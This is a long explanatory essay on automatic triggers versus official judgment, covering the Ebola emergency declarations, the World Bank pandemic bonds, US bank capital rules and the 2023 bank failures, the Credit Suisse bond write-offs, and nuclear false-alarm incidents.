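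WHO acted quickly once it had a diagnosis, declaring an emergency two days after laboratories confirmed the virus. But the first known patient had fallen ill on 24 April, 21 days before that confirmation. A faster decision after confirmation could have saved only a day or two.

The outbreak still grew, reaching 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), which calls rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. In the three weeks to that date, more than 60% of deaths occurred outside treatment centres. Uganda fared far better under the same declaration. In August, WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) praised its rapid control of the disease and noted that it had found no new cases since 16 July. The emergency remains in force.

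### How the pandemic bonds worked

The World Bank designed its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the West African epidemic, when large sums of foreign aid arrived late. Proto Thema's *World Bank issues first bond to tackle pandemic disease* (2017) reports the bank's estimate that early money would have cut the death toll of about 11,000 by 90%. That estimate was optimistic because it assumed that health workers could have turned money into treatment and safe burials within weeks. The 2026 outbreak shows that many things besides a lack of money can hold up that work.

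The facility raised part of its money through catastrophe bonds. Investors lend money, which the issuer sets aside, and receive a high rate of interest. If a catastrophe meets the conditions in the contract, they lose some or all of what they lent, and the money goes to relief. Otherwise they get it back when the bond matures. The facility's bonds had a parametric trigger, so nobody had to assess the damage. Artemis, a trade publication, reported before the sale that the trigger would use WHO's counts of cases and deaths.

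The World Bank (2017) sold $320 million of the bonds in two classes. Class A, worth $225 million, covered influenza and coronaviruses. Class B, worth $95 million, covered coronaviruses, filoviruses (the family that includes Ebola) and three other diseases. Investors earned a benchmark interest rate plus 6.5% a year on Class A and plus 11.1% on Class B. Since they could have earned roughly the benchmark rate elsewhere at little risk, the extra interest was the price of the insurance:

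0.065 × $225 million + 0.111 × $95 million = $25.2 million a year.

Donor countries covered this cost. Insurance contracts called swaps provided further cover on similar terms.

For a coronavirus, the World Bank (2020) lists these conditions, all of which had to hold:

- The running total of cases had reached 250.
- At least 250 people had died in countries that belong to the World Bank's main lending groups.
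- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- Confirmed cases made up more than 20% of all cases.
- More than one country had recorded at least 20 deaths.
- The number of cases was growing exponentially, as calculated by AIR Worldwide, an independent risk-modelling firm.

A payout from Class A also required more than 2,500 deaths, according to Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*.

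Requiring every condition to be met reduces false activations but makes missed ones much more likely. If a real emergency met each of six conditions 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The actual conditions were not independent, since an outbreak with many deaths has usually spread and lasted a while, so the true figure would be higher. Still, one badly chosen condition could block a payment even if the outbreak easily met the rest.

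### Why the bonds did not pay for Ebola in Congo

For Ebola, 250 confirmed deaths would release 30% of Class B, or $28.5 million. Insurance Insider ILS's *Pandemic bond closer to trigger as Ebola deaths rise* put the toll at 220, and Artemis reported in December 2018 that it had passed 250. By then the outbreak was four months old and still growing.

The bonds' remaining condition was cross-border spread, with at least 20 deaths in a second country. Uganda had only four cases in the whole outbreak. More than 2,200 people died in Congo before the outbreak ended in June 2020, but the bonds never paid out for it. This was a missed activation, although the trigger worked as the contract required.

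The West African epidemic, which inspired the bonds, helps to explain the choice of conditions. It spread early through three fairly small neighbouring countries, each of which soon had more than 20 deaths. On WHO's published counts, it would probably have met the later bond conditions by early July 2014, about a month before the declaration. The same conditions missed the next emergency, in Congo, a country about the size of western Europe where an epidemic can kill thousands of people without causing many deaths abroad.

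The World Bank says it chose the triggers with WHO, using historical data on the diseases covered. Filovirus outbreaks provided little useful data because most had been small and local. The bonds' designers had only one Ebola epidemic on the scale they were insuring against, while stock exchanges could test a 7% threshold against decades of daily prices.

There was also a financial reason for strict conditions. The 2026 outbreak was Congo's 17th since 1976, or about one every three years. If every outbreak cost Class B investors all their money, they would lose a third of it in an average year. They would want at least 33% in extra interest, so donors would pay about $32 million a year for $95 million of cover. At that price, donors would do better to keep the money in a bank account. Insurance works better for rare disasters, and the two-country rule kept payouts rare.

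### The COVID-19 payout

COVID-19 killed far more than 250 people in its first two months. By the end of February 2020, China had reported more than 2,500 deaths and Iran more than 20. The bonds still couldn't pay out, because the required 12-week wait from 31 December 2019 didn't end until 24 March.

AIR Worldwide announced on 17 April that the outbreak had met every condition. The case figures it used were probably more than two weeks old. The World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020) reports 4,653 cases in the world's poorest countries when the conditions were met, or 0.62% of the global total. That percentage implies a global total of about 750,000, which was WHO's count at the end of March. By 24 April the poorest countries had 35,195 cases, more than seven times as many.

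The payout was $195.84 million. Bondholders lost $132.5 million, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020). That equals a sixth of Class A and all of Class B. The World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)* records the other $63.34 million, which arrived on 24 April. The World Bank divided the total among 64 countries on 27 April, although the bondholders' share was not due until 15 May. That was 136 days after the first warning, while WHO had declared the emergency 30 days after it.

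Each country received between $1 million and $15 million, depending mainly on its population and reported cases, according to the World Bank (2020). Countries with less testing therefore stood to receive less, however many people were ill. Any pressure to manipulate the figures was probably towards undercounting, because a country could lose much more in trade and tourism by reporting a large outbreak than the few million dollars it might gain by inflating its count.

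### Whether the bonds were worth the money

Critics mostly complained that the money came late and the conditions were too strict. Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds* described a four-month wait to learn whether and how the bonds would pay. The Wall Street Journal reported that disaster-aid specialists harshly criticized the delay. Payments also varied by disease, bond class and death count, so a health minister could not easily tell what help to expect.

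Some critics objected to the whole idea of the bonds. *Global health futures?* (Erikson, 2019) treated the facility as an example of a wider trend towards funding health aid through financial devices that give investors a chance to profit. Investors collected interest throughout the 2018 Ebola outbreak without losing anything. But the extra interest on the bonds came to roughly $75 million over three years, and bondholders then lost $132.5 million. In cash terms alone, the donors did well. They were also lucky, because a pandemic arrived four months before the bonds matured.

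Defenders could point out that investors need to be able to estimate the risk of a payout. They can estimate how often an outbreak will kill 250 people in two countries, but not how often a World Bank official will judge one serious enough. If officials had controlled the payout, investors would have demanded more interest or not bought the bonds. Reuters' *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks* (2017) predicted that the money would arrive much faster than in 2014. The formula did remove arguments about whether to pay, and no donor had to be persuaded to give once AIR Worldwide had reported.

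The facility also had a separate cash window, from which officials could pay for outbreaks that did not meet the bond conditions. This window provided about $61 million for the Ebola outbreaks in Congo between 2018 and 2020. The World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* describes both windows as able to pay governments and approved responders such as WHO and UNICEF directly. Having both was sensible, since officials could respond to outbreaks that the formula missed. But all the facility's money for the outbreak most like the one it was created for came from the discretionary window.

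The bonds' three-year term was due to end in July 2020. The World Bank had planned a second issue but dropped it that year, after long criticism of the first, and closed the facility on 30 April 2021. By then the bank had committed up to $160 billion, more than 800 times the facility's $195.84 million, to fighting COVID-19 and its effects through programmes that did not depend on a formula.

### Judgment, numbers and late data

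WHO could have avoided the delays in West Africa and in June 2019 with the information it had at the time. In West Africa, its officials had months of reports and the power to act, and in June 2019 the committee knew that Ebola had crossed a border. Both delays were failures of judgment, so better data would not have helped much. A simple rule might have, because it would have applied regardless of angry governments or lost trade.

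The bonds failed in Congo because of the two-country condition. Deaths in Congo had reached the required level, but Uganda was 16 deaths short, and better testing would not have changed that. The 12-week wait, also a design choice, held back the COVID-19 money for more than three weeks after the outbreak had met the conditions on deaths and countries. Officials with the power to waive a condition could have corrected these errors in the numbers, but investors had bought the bonds partly because nobody had that power.

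Late data can harm both designs, but it probably harms automatic triggers more. In January 2020 the committee met two days after China confirmed that the virus spread between people, and it split partly because it knew so little. In 2026 the failed tests held up the declaration for days. But once the diagnosis came, Tedros could reason from the two unrelated cases in Kampala and the high share of positive samples. A formula could have used these signs only if someone had thought to include them. On the day of the declaration, about 3% of Congo's cases were confirmed, far below the 20% that the bonds had required for a coronavirus. A week later Congo had only ten confirmed deaths, and WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) warned readers to treat the counts with caution because of delays.

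## Bank capital rules and the failures of 2023

The World Bank's pandemic bonds left officials no discretion because investors wanted a risk they could estimate. Congress restricted bank regulators' discretion in 1991 because regulators had let insolvent savings banks stay open for much of the 1980s while the banks' losses grew.

### The cost of waiting

American savings banks, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and made long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates jumped around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their mortgages earned. By the end of 1982, about 415 were insolvent when intangible assets such as goodwill were excluded. Regulators closed relatively few of them. Regulators also cut the minimum capital requirement from 5% to 3% and loosened the accounting rules, so many insolvent thrifts met the minimum on paper.

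Regulators may let a weak bank stay open because it could recover and because closing it would make a hidden loss public. Economists call this forbearance, and it can increase the insurance fund's expected loss. Suppose a thrift owes insured depositors 100 and has assets worth 98. Closing it today would cost the fund 2. If it stays open, its owners can make a loan with an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 30. The loan loses 5 on average, but the owners would keep 18 if it succeeded and lose nothing if it failed, because their stake is already worthless. The fund would owe 32 if the loan failed, so its expected loss would rise from 2 to 16.

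Some of the forbearance was clearly paralysis. In 1987 five US senators met the regulators who were examining Lincoln Savings, a California thrift whose owner had raised money for the senators. The regional examiners wanted to seize the thrift that year, but regulators waited until 1989, and its failure cost about $3 billion. Other delays were easier to justify, because the thrifts' insurance fund couldn't afford to pay off depositors at every insolvent thrift. The whole crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

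The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar habits among the regulators of ordinary banks. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) looked at 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half the cases, neither the bank's capital nor its underlying problems improved. Regulators had wide discretion but preferred to work informally with the banks. GAO judged that they could and should have acted more strongly in 37 cases. It proposed tripwires tied to unsafe practices, which would force regulators to act before capital fell. Congress passed a law later that year, but it made action mandatory mainly after capital had fallen.

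### Five categories

A bank's capital is roughly the value of its assets minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. Under the 1991 system, called prompt corrective action, regulators must sort banks into categories by capital and take harsher steps as a bank's capital declines. The table gives the thresholds in force when GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reviewed the system, with the main consequences of each category. The risk-based ratios give safer assets less weight. Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' equity, and the leverage ratio is Tier 1 capital divided by average total assets.

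| Category | Total risk-based capital | Tier 1 risk-based capital | Leverage | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% | Must file a plan to restore capital; limits on growth |
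| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% | Regulator must impose more, such as a share sale, a merger or new managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | Closure, generally within 90 days, once tangible equity is 2% of assets or less |

A bank is undercapitalised if it falls below any one of the required capital ratios. For example, a fast-growing bank with 9% total capital and 6% Tier 1 capital is undercapitalised if its leverage ratio is 3.5%. The law, as published on govinfo, defines a significantly undercapitalised bank only as one "significantly below" a required minimum, so regulators set the threshold. Since 2015 they have required more Tier 1 capital and applied a separate test of common equity.

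The closure rule is nearly automatic. A regulator still has to take over the bank, and may take a different action if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees that it would better protect the insurance fund. But the regulator has to record its reasons, and the permission lapses after 90 days unless both agencies renew it. As with OpenAI's 30-minute rule, whoever wants to carry on has to justify it.

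### An accurate trigger that fired too late

From 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories, and 270 of them failed. Only 25 other banks failed, so the trigger flagged 92% of the banks that failed. It also rarely flagged sound banks, since 539 of the 569 had failed, had dissolved or were still in trouble by the end of the period.

All 270 failures still cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that had never triggered the rule. After accounting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action reduced losses by one to three percentage points, but this reduction was not statistically significant.

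If a bank closes with real equity of 2% of assets, the deposit insurance fund should lose little or nothing. Selling a failed bank's loans quickly always costs something, but a median loss above a quarter of assets means most of the losses had occurred before the reported ratio fell to the closure threshold.

Many banks also lost capital too quickly for a system of gradual steps. Of the 270, 40% were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when regulators first applied the rule. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less.

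Regulators often knew a bank was in trouble long before it failed. Among 252 failed banks, 82.5% had been on a watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days. That share fell to about 22% for later failures. The law left regulators much less room to delay once a bank's capital ran low, but it still largely let them decide whether to act earlier, when action could have saved money.

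GAO's comparison probably understates the law's benefits because it can't include banks that raised capital early to avoid the trigger. FDIC officials said that banks often held more than the minimum for this reason. State regulators also found the rule useful when politicians or owners pressed them to keep a bank open. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review involving the Federal Reserve's inspector general, found that regulators had applied the rule appropriately but that its reliance on capital limited its effect.

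### Why capital figures lag

A bank's capital falls on paper only when the bank records a loss. For most loans, American accounting rules at the time required banks to wait until a loss was probable before recording it. Suppose a bank has loans of 100 and capital of 8. Borrowers who owe 10 are in difficulty, and the bank will eventually lose half of that. The losses will reduce its capital to 3, but if it has recorded a loss of only 1, it reports 7. Newer rules help by requiring banks to estimate losses over the whole life of a loan, but banks still make the estimates themselves.

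Late payments show up sooner than falling capital levels. In early 2008, seriously overdue loans and repossessed property made up 4.54% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.25% at healthy banks. Using a statistical model that combined such figures, GAO estimated that the average chance of failure within a year was about 20% for banks that later failed without triggering the capital rule and about 3% for healthy banks.

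An earlier trigger would produce more false activations. Suppose that 300 of 8,500 banks will fail, and that a test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It would flag 270 failing banks and 820 sound ones. That evidence would not justify closing banks, but it might justify requiring each flagged bank to produce a plan or stop growing. The nuclear emergency classes work similarly, with weaker evidence leading to milder measures.

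### Capital that existed on paper

A bank's managers prepare the figures that decide its capital category, and the bank can benefit greatly from staying just above a threshold. In May 2008 IndyMac, a large Californian thrift, was about to lose its well-capitalised status and with it the freedom to take brokered deposits. The regulatory official responsible for the trigger helped the thrift to game it, by letting it count $18 million that its parent company paid in that month as if the money had arrived by 31 March. The thrift failed in July, which cost the insurance fund more than $10 billion. The $18 million would not have saved it, but backdating the payment delayed a restriction while the thrift's condition was getting worse.

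A trigger based on quarterly reports also gives banks time to adjust their balance sheets before each report. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank outside the prompt corrective action system, recorded some short-term borrowing as sales of assets. According to the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, this removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of the second quarter of 2008. Lehman took the assets back days later.

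### Silicon Valley Bank

Ordinary accounting rules kept Silicon Valley Bank's losses out of its capital. The bank served technology start-ups and their investors, whose deposits grew rapidly during the boom of 2020 and 2021. It put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds when interest rates were low.

A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth only about 80% of its face value once new bonds pay 4%. An owner who holds it for the full ten years still gets the face value back. Accounting rules therefore let banks ignore falls in the market price of bonds that they intend to hold to maturity. But a bank can hold them that long only if its depositors don't withdraw so much money that it has to sell.

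The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) puts the unrecorded losses on these bonds at $15.2 billion at the end of 2022, against equity of $15.5 billion. Deducting them would have left about $0.3 billion of equity against more than $200 billion of assets, far below the 2% closure line. Tax relief might have reduced the loss, but only if the bank had stayed profitable. The bank was officially well capitalised, and examiners rated its capital 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). In August 2022 they also rated its liquidity, or ability to meet withdrawals, 2.

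On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's parent announced that the bank had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and that it planned to raise $2 billion in capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, a quarter of all deposits. By 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank, they had asked for another $100 billion. More than 94% of deposits had been uninsured at the end of 2022, so most of the money belonged to customers who had good reason to withdraw before others did. By comparison, Washington Mutual, the largest US bank failure, lost about $17 billion in deposits over ten days in 2008.

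No capital trigger had fired. An accurate quarterly ratio might have led officials to act in 2022, but it could not have helped them during a two-day run. A trigger based on market values could also raise false alarms. US banks had about $620 billion of unrealized losses on their bonds at the end of 2022, and nearly all of those banks survived.

Supervisors had other warnings. The bank's assets grew by 198% between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33% at 19 similar banks, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). As interest rates rose in 2022, the bank removed its protection against further rises. Supervisors began work on an enforcement action in August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed, according to a GAO finding quoted in regreport.info's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). The Federal Reserve's *Key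 Takeaways* says that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was. A mandatory deadline would therefore have corrected the supervisors' delay but not their poor understanding of the bank's vulnerability.

In 2011 GAO recommended triggers based on something other than capital, and regulators considered them but adopted none. In 2024 it asked Congress to consider requiring them. Congress had not acted by February 2026, and in August the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its procedures for moving from a warning to enforcement. GAO (2024) also thought the lack of enforceable Federal Reserve standards on governance may have slowed action against Silicon Valley Bank. In 2023 the FDIC told examiners to consider stronger action when a bank leaves a problem uncorrected for a full examination cycle. The FDIC told GAO that it planned to make stronger action an expected requirement,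 because examiners can consider it without taking it.

### Protecting every depositor

The 1991 law also requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs the insurance fund least, which usually leaves large depositors with losses. It allows an exception if following the rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must each recommend the exception by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury secretary decides after consulting the president.

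On Sunday 12 March, two days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, the Treasury secretary, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve used the systemic risk exception to protect all depositors there and at Signature Bank, which New York's regulator closed that day. The need for agreement among several institutions did not prevent them from acting, although the weekend gave them time they would not have had midweek. Shareholders lost their money, and the FDIC later charged other banks to recover the cost of protecting uninsured deposits.

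The rescue may well have prevented runs on other banks. It also weakened the government's promise to insure only $250,000 per depositor, an example of the commitment problem Kydland and Prescott described.

### Credit Suisse's bonds

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had issued additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which were meant to absorb losses before the bank failed. Investors would lose their entire investment if the bank's main capital ratio fell below a set threshold, which was at most 7%. At the end of 2022 the ratio was 14.1%.

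In addition to the automatic trigger, the bond contracts allowed a write-off after a "viability event", which depended partly on official judgment. One type of viability event required the bank to receive public support that improved its capital.

On 19 March 2023, after customers had withdrawn large sums from Credit Suisse, Swiss officials arranged for UBS to take it over. The government amended an emergency ordinance that day to let FINMA, the financial regulator, order a write-off, and FINMA wrote off bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. Shareholders, who normally lose their money before bondholders, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

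About 3,000 investors went to court, and on 1 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order. Its *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) explains that the bank still met its capital requirements and that the state's help had provided cash rather than capital, so no viability event had occurred. The judges also found that the order had no adequate basis in legislation and that the emergency provision was unconstitutional in several respects. They did not decide whether investors should get their money back.

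CDBF's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025), a Swiss legal commentary, argues that the ruling separates cash and capital too sharply. Depositors were leaving because they expected further losses, and the bank could not have raised enough capital to reassure them. Without the write-off, UBS might have refused the deal or demanded a larger state guarantee. This explains well why officials wanted the power to write off the debt, but it doesn't show that the contract gave them that power. According to the commentary, Credit Suisse itself wrote in an email that afternoon that the terms did not permit a write-off.

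FINMA (2025) announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. The Federal Administrative Court has suspended all the other cases, about 360 in total, until the appeal is decided (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). Bondholders have had no success in the United States, where a New York appeals court rejected their suit against Switzerland in July 2026 (Frank, *CS-Übernahme*, 2026).

Two other Supreme Court rulings have favoured the Swiss authorities. One upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue, as Feller and Frey (2026) describe in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*. In the other, the court found that the finance department had lawfully cancelled bonuses for the bank's top three levels of management, overturning a lower court that had read the law more narrowly, according to *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*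 (2026). The bonus ruling may encourage FINMA, but it rested on a provision of the Banking Act about pay at rescued banks, whereas the bond case concerns property rights and an emergency ordinance. The bond appeal was still pending when Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) appeared on 22 October.

### Using market prices as a trigger

Share and bond prices change constantly, and a bank's accountants don't set them. In *Prompt Corrective Action*, Plosser (2010) argued that discretionary supervision could not prevent crises alone, and discussed market-based mechanisms as another form of prompt corrective action. One proposal was a bond that converts into shares when the bank's share price falls below a set level. In *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, Sundaresan and Wang (2015) showed that such a trigger can leave the shares without a unique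 equilibrium price.

Take a bank with 100 shares, a convertible bond worth $20, and a total of V dollars to divide between the owners of both. The bond turns into m new shares if the share price falls below $1. The price is

(V − 20) / 100 without conversion, and V / (100 + m) with it.

Suppose V is $130 and m is 50. If investors expect no conversion, a share is worth $1.10 and the bond does not convert. If they expect conversion, a share is worth $0.87, low enough to trigger it. Either expectation would prove correct, so a rumour or one large sale could determine which price holds. This resembles the magnet effect, except that here the fear of conversion alone can justify the lower price.

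Now suppose V is $115 and m is 10. If the bond does not convert, a share is worth $0.95, so the bond must convert. If it does convert, a share is worth $1.05, so it should not have converted. No share price is therefore consistent with the rule. A bond that is wiped out instead of converted, like Credit Suisse's, has the same problem, because wiping it out makes the shares more valuable.

The contradiction disappears if m is 20. The new shares are then worth $20 at the trigger price, so conversion transfers no value between shareholders and bondholders. But managers and shareholders then have little reason to avoid the trigger, and conversion was meant partly to give them one. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) later corrected part of the theory, showing that a single price can exist when conversion favours bondholders and trading is continuous. That makes the first example less worrying in a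 market that never closes and where prices never jump.

An official who decides by watching the market price faces a different problem, which *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) analyses. Suppose the official wants to rescue any bank worth less than 50, and a rescue adds 10 to a bank's value. Investors who expect this will pay 55 for a bank worth 45. They will also pay 55 for a bank that is worth 55 and needs no help, so the official can't tell the two apart from the price. If the official does nothing at 55, the weaker bank's price will fall to 45 and reveal the problem. But the official will then want to rescue it, which brings the price back to 55.

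An official whose estimate is always within 5 of a bank's true value can tell a bank worth 45 from one worth 55. Market prices are therefore most useful to supervisors who already have good information, and they are a poor replacement for examining the bank.

The failures of 2023 show both the appeal and the limits of relying on market prices. Silicon Valley Bank's shares lost about two-thirds of their value during 2022, long before any capital trigger could have fired, but so did the shares of many technology companies that survived. Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds were trading at about 30% of face value before the final weekend. As CDBF points out, investors were already speculating about outcomes including a takeover, so the price reflected both their view of the bank and their guesses about what officials would do.

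## False missile warnings and decisions that cannot be undone

Investors who lost their Credit Suisse bonds can ask a court for their money back. Nobody can call back a nuclear missile, and a country that thinks it is under attack may have only minutes to decide whether to launch its own. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. These are four of the best-documented false warnings:

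| Date | What the warning showed | Independent check | Time to impact, if real | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack on the US, including over 200 submarine missiles | Satellites and radars | Minutes for the submarine missiles | In six to eight minutes |
| 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200 submarine missiles; later 2,020 land-based ones | Satellites and radars | Minutes for the submarine missiles | Within minutes |
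| 6 June 1980 | About 2,000 land-based missiles | Satellites and radars | About 30 minutes | Within minutes |
| 26 September 1983 | Five US land-based missiles | Ground radar, but only later | About 30 minutes | In about two minutes |

### Two kinds of sensor

Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators who investigated the June alarms, describe the American system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and ground radars track the missile minutes later. Like a reactor's different gauges, the satellites and radars measure different things, so a single natural effect is unlikely to produce false readings in both.

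The North American air defence command (NORAD), based in Colorado, analysed the data, and its commander judged whether an attack was under way. Three other command posts received NORAD's analysis and some data directly from the sensors. One was at the Pentagon, and another belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Only the president could order a nuclear attack.

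The command posts held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, or nearly two a week. In 1979 and 1980 they held four higher-level conferences, which brought in senior commanders. They never held the final kind, which includes the president.

One of the four took place in October 1979, after a radar tracked a rocket body falling out of orbit and produced a false report of a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, an aide to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the call that night. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes Odom wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

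### A test attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live displays, and the computers passed it to the other command posts. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the incident to President Carter in a memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed discrepancies. The satellites and radars were working normally but showed no attack. Brown wrote that officials judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

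By then, ten fighters had already taken off in response, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). No nuclear-armed aircraft were activated.

Brown concluded that the system was fundamentally sound. That conclusion was generous, because staff had been testing software on the computers that handled real warnings. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but didn't get one because of a lack of funds. After the false alarm it got a separate test site, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Investigators could not reproduce the failure, and NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

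### The 46-cent chip

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so its officers couldn't see the false numbers.

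In less than two minutes, SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The controller had instructions to do so on any indication of an attack, so in practice this was close to an automatic trigger, even though a person gave the order.

All the command posts concluded within minutes that the warning was false, because the sensors showed nothing and the numbers followed no sensible pattern. Even so, the alert lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Calling the conference set off further precautions, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

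Three days later, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false numbers reappeared, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, records that a software change made after the first alarm did not catch the second. NORAD then changed the format of the test message and installed a display of what it was sending out. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting crews.

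Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war, but GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Starting engines falls far short of launching missiles, so the senators were probably right about the June alarms. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, pointed out that officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. On 15 March 1980 Soviet forces had fired four submarine missiles in training, and one at first appeared to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have shown real launches alongside the false warning.

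### Petrov's five missiles

Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* attributes the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up, which maximized the reflection towards the satellite.

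Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual.

The empty radar screens were weak evidence of a false alarm when Petrov called his superiors. He said in an interview that he called after two minutes, and radar would have picked up the missiles only minutes later, so the screens would probably have been empty in a real attack too. The small number of missiles reported was better evidence, but relying on it meant guessing at American plans. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) quotes Petrov describing "a funny feeling in my gut". He was right, but he had no independent confirmation when he made the call.

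PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article by a former intern at the Russian research group, denies that Petrov prevented a war. A retired general told its author that the satellites were still being tested and were not yet part of the decision-making chain. Petrov's job was to report the signal to a higher centre, which would check it against other sensors. The article also notes that Petrov's story changed between interviews. Soviet plans also relied mainly on retaliating after an attack, so a launch before any nuclear explosions on Soviet territory was unlikely.

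These are good reasons to doubt that Petrov alone kept the alarm from leading to war, but they don't show that the report was unimportant. His superiors also had little time, and a message confirming the attack would have made it harder for them to recognize the alarm as false. At its peak, the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads ready to use at short notice, according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025).

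### Hawaii's 38 minutes

On 13 January 2018 a state emergency officer in Hawaii sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the islands. No sensor had detected a missile. A supervisor had started an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message that included both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill". The officer believed the threat was real, although colleagues who heard the same recording understood it was a drill.

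The software displayed a prompt to confirm the alert, and the officer clicked yes. This kind of prompt can catch an accidental click but not a mistaken belief, because the person who holds the belief is also the one who confirms the alert.

About three minutes after the alert, US Pacific Command confirmed to the state that there was no missile. Staff soon cancelled the alert, but this only stopped it from reaching more phones. They had no correction ready for people who had already received it and weren't sure whether they needed federal approval to send one. The correction went out 38 minutes after the alert, by which time a missile from North Korea would have landed. SpaceWar's *US official defends early warning systems after Hawaii failure* reports that Tulsi Gabbard, who represented Hawaii in Congress, had checked with officials and announced much earlier that the alarm was false.

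An override reduces the harm from a false activation only if someone can use it quickly. Hawaii had a prepared missile warning but no prepared cancellation. The state later wrote a correction message and required a second officer to approve each alert. One speaker at a US Senate hearing argued for a larger change, saying that the people who first learn of a missile attack should warn the public. That would put the federal government in charge of missile warnings, since it runs the sensors.

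### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them or cut their communications before they could order retaliation, so the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter in the 1980s. The National Security Archive, drawing on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes a small crew in a deep bunker who could launch rockets if preset conditions were met, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. These rockets would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos. In Hoffman's account, leaders first had to activate the system during a crisis.

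This is a conditional power that passes authority to people who don't normally have it.

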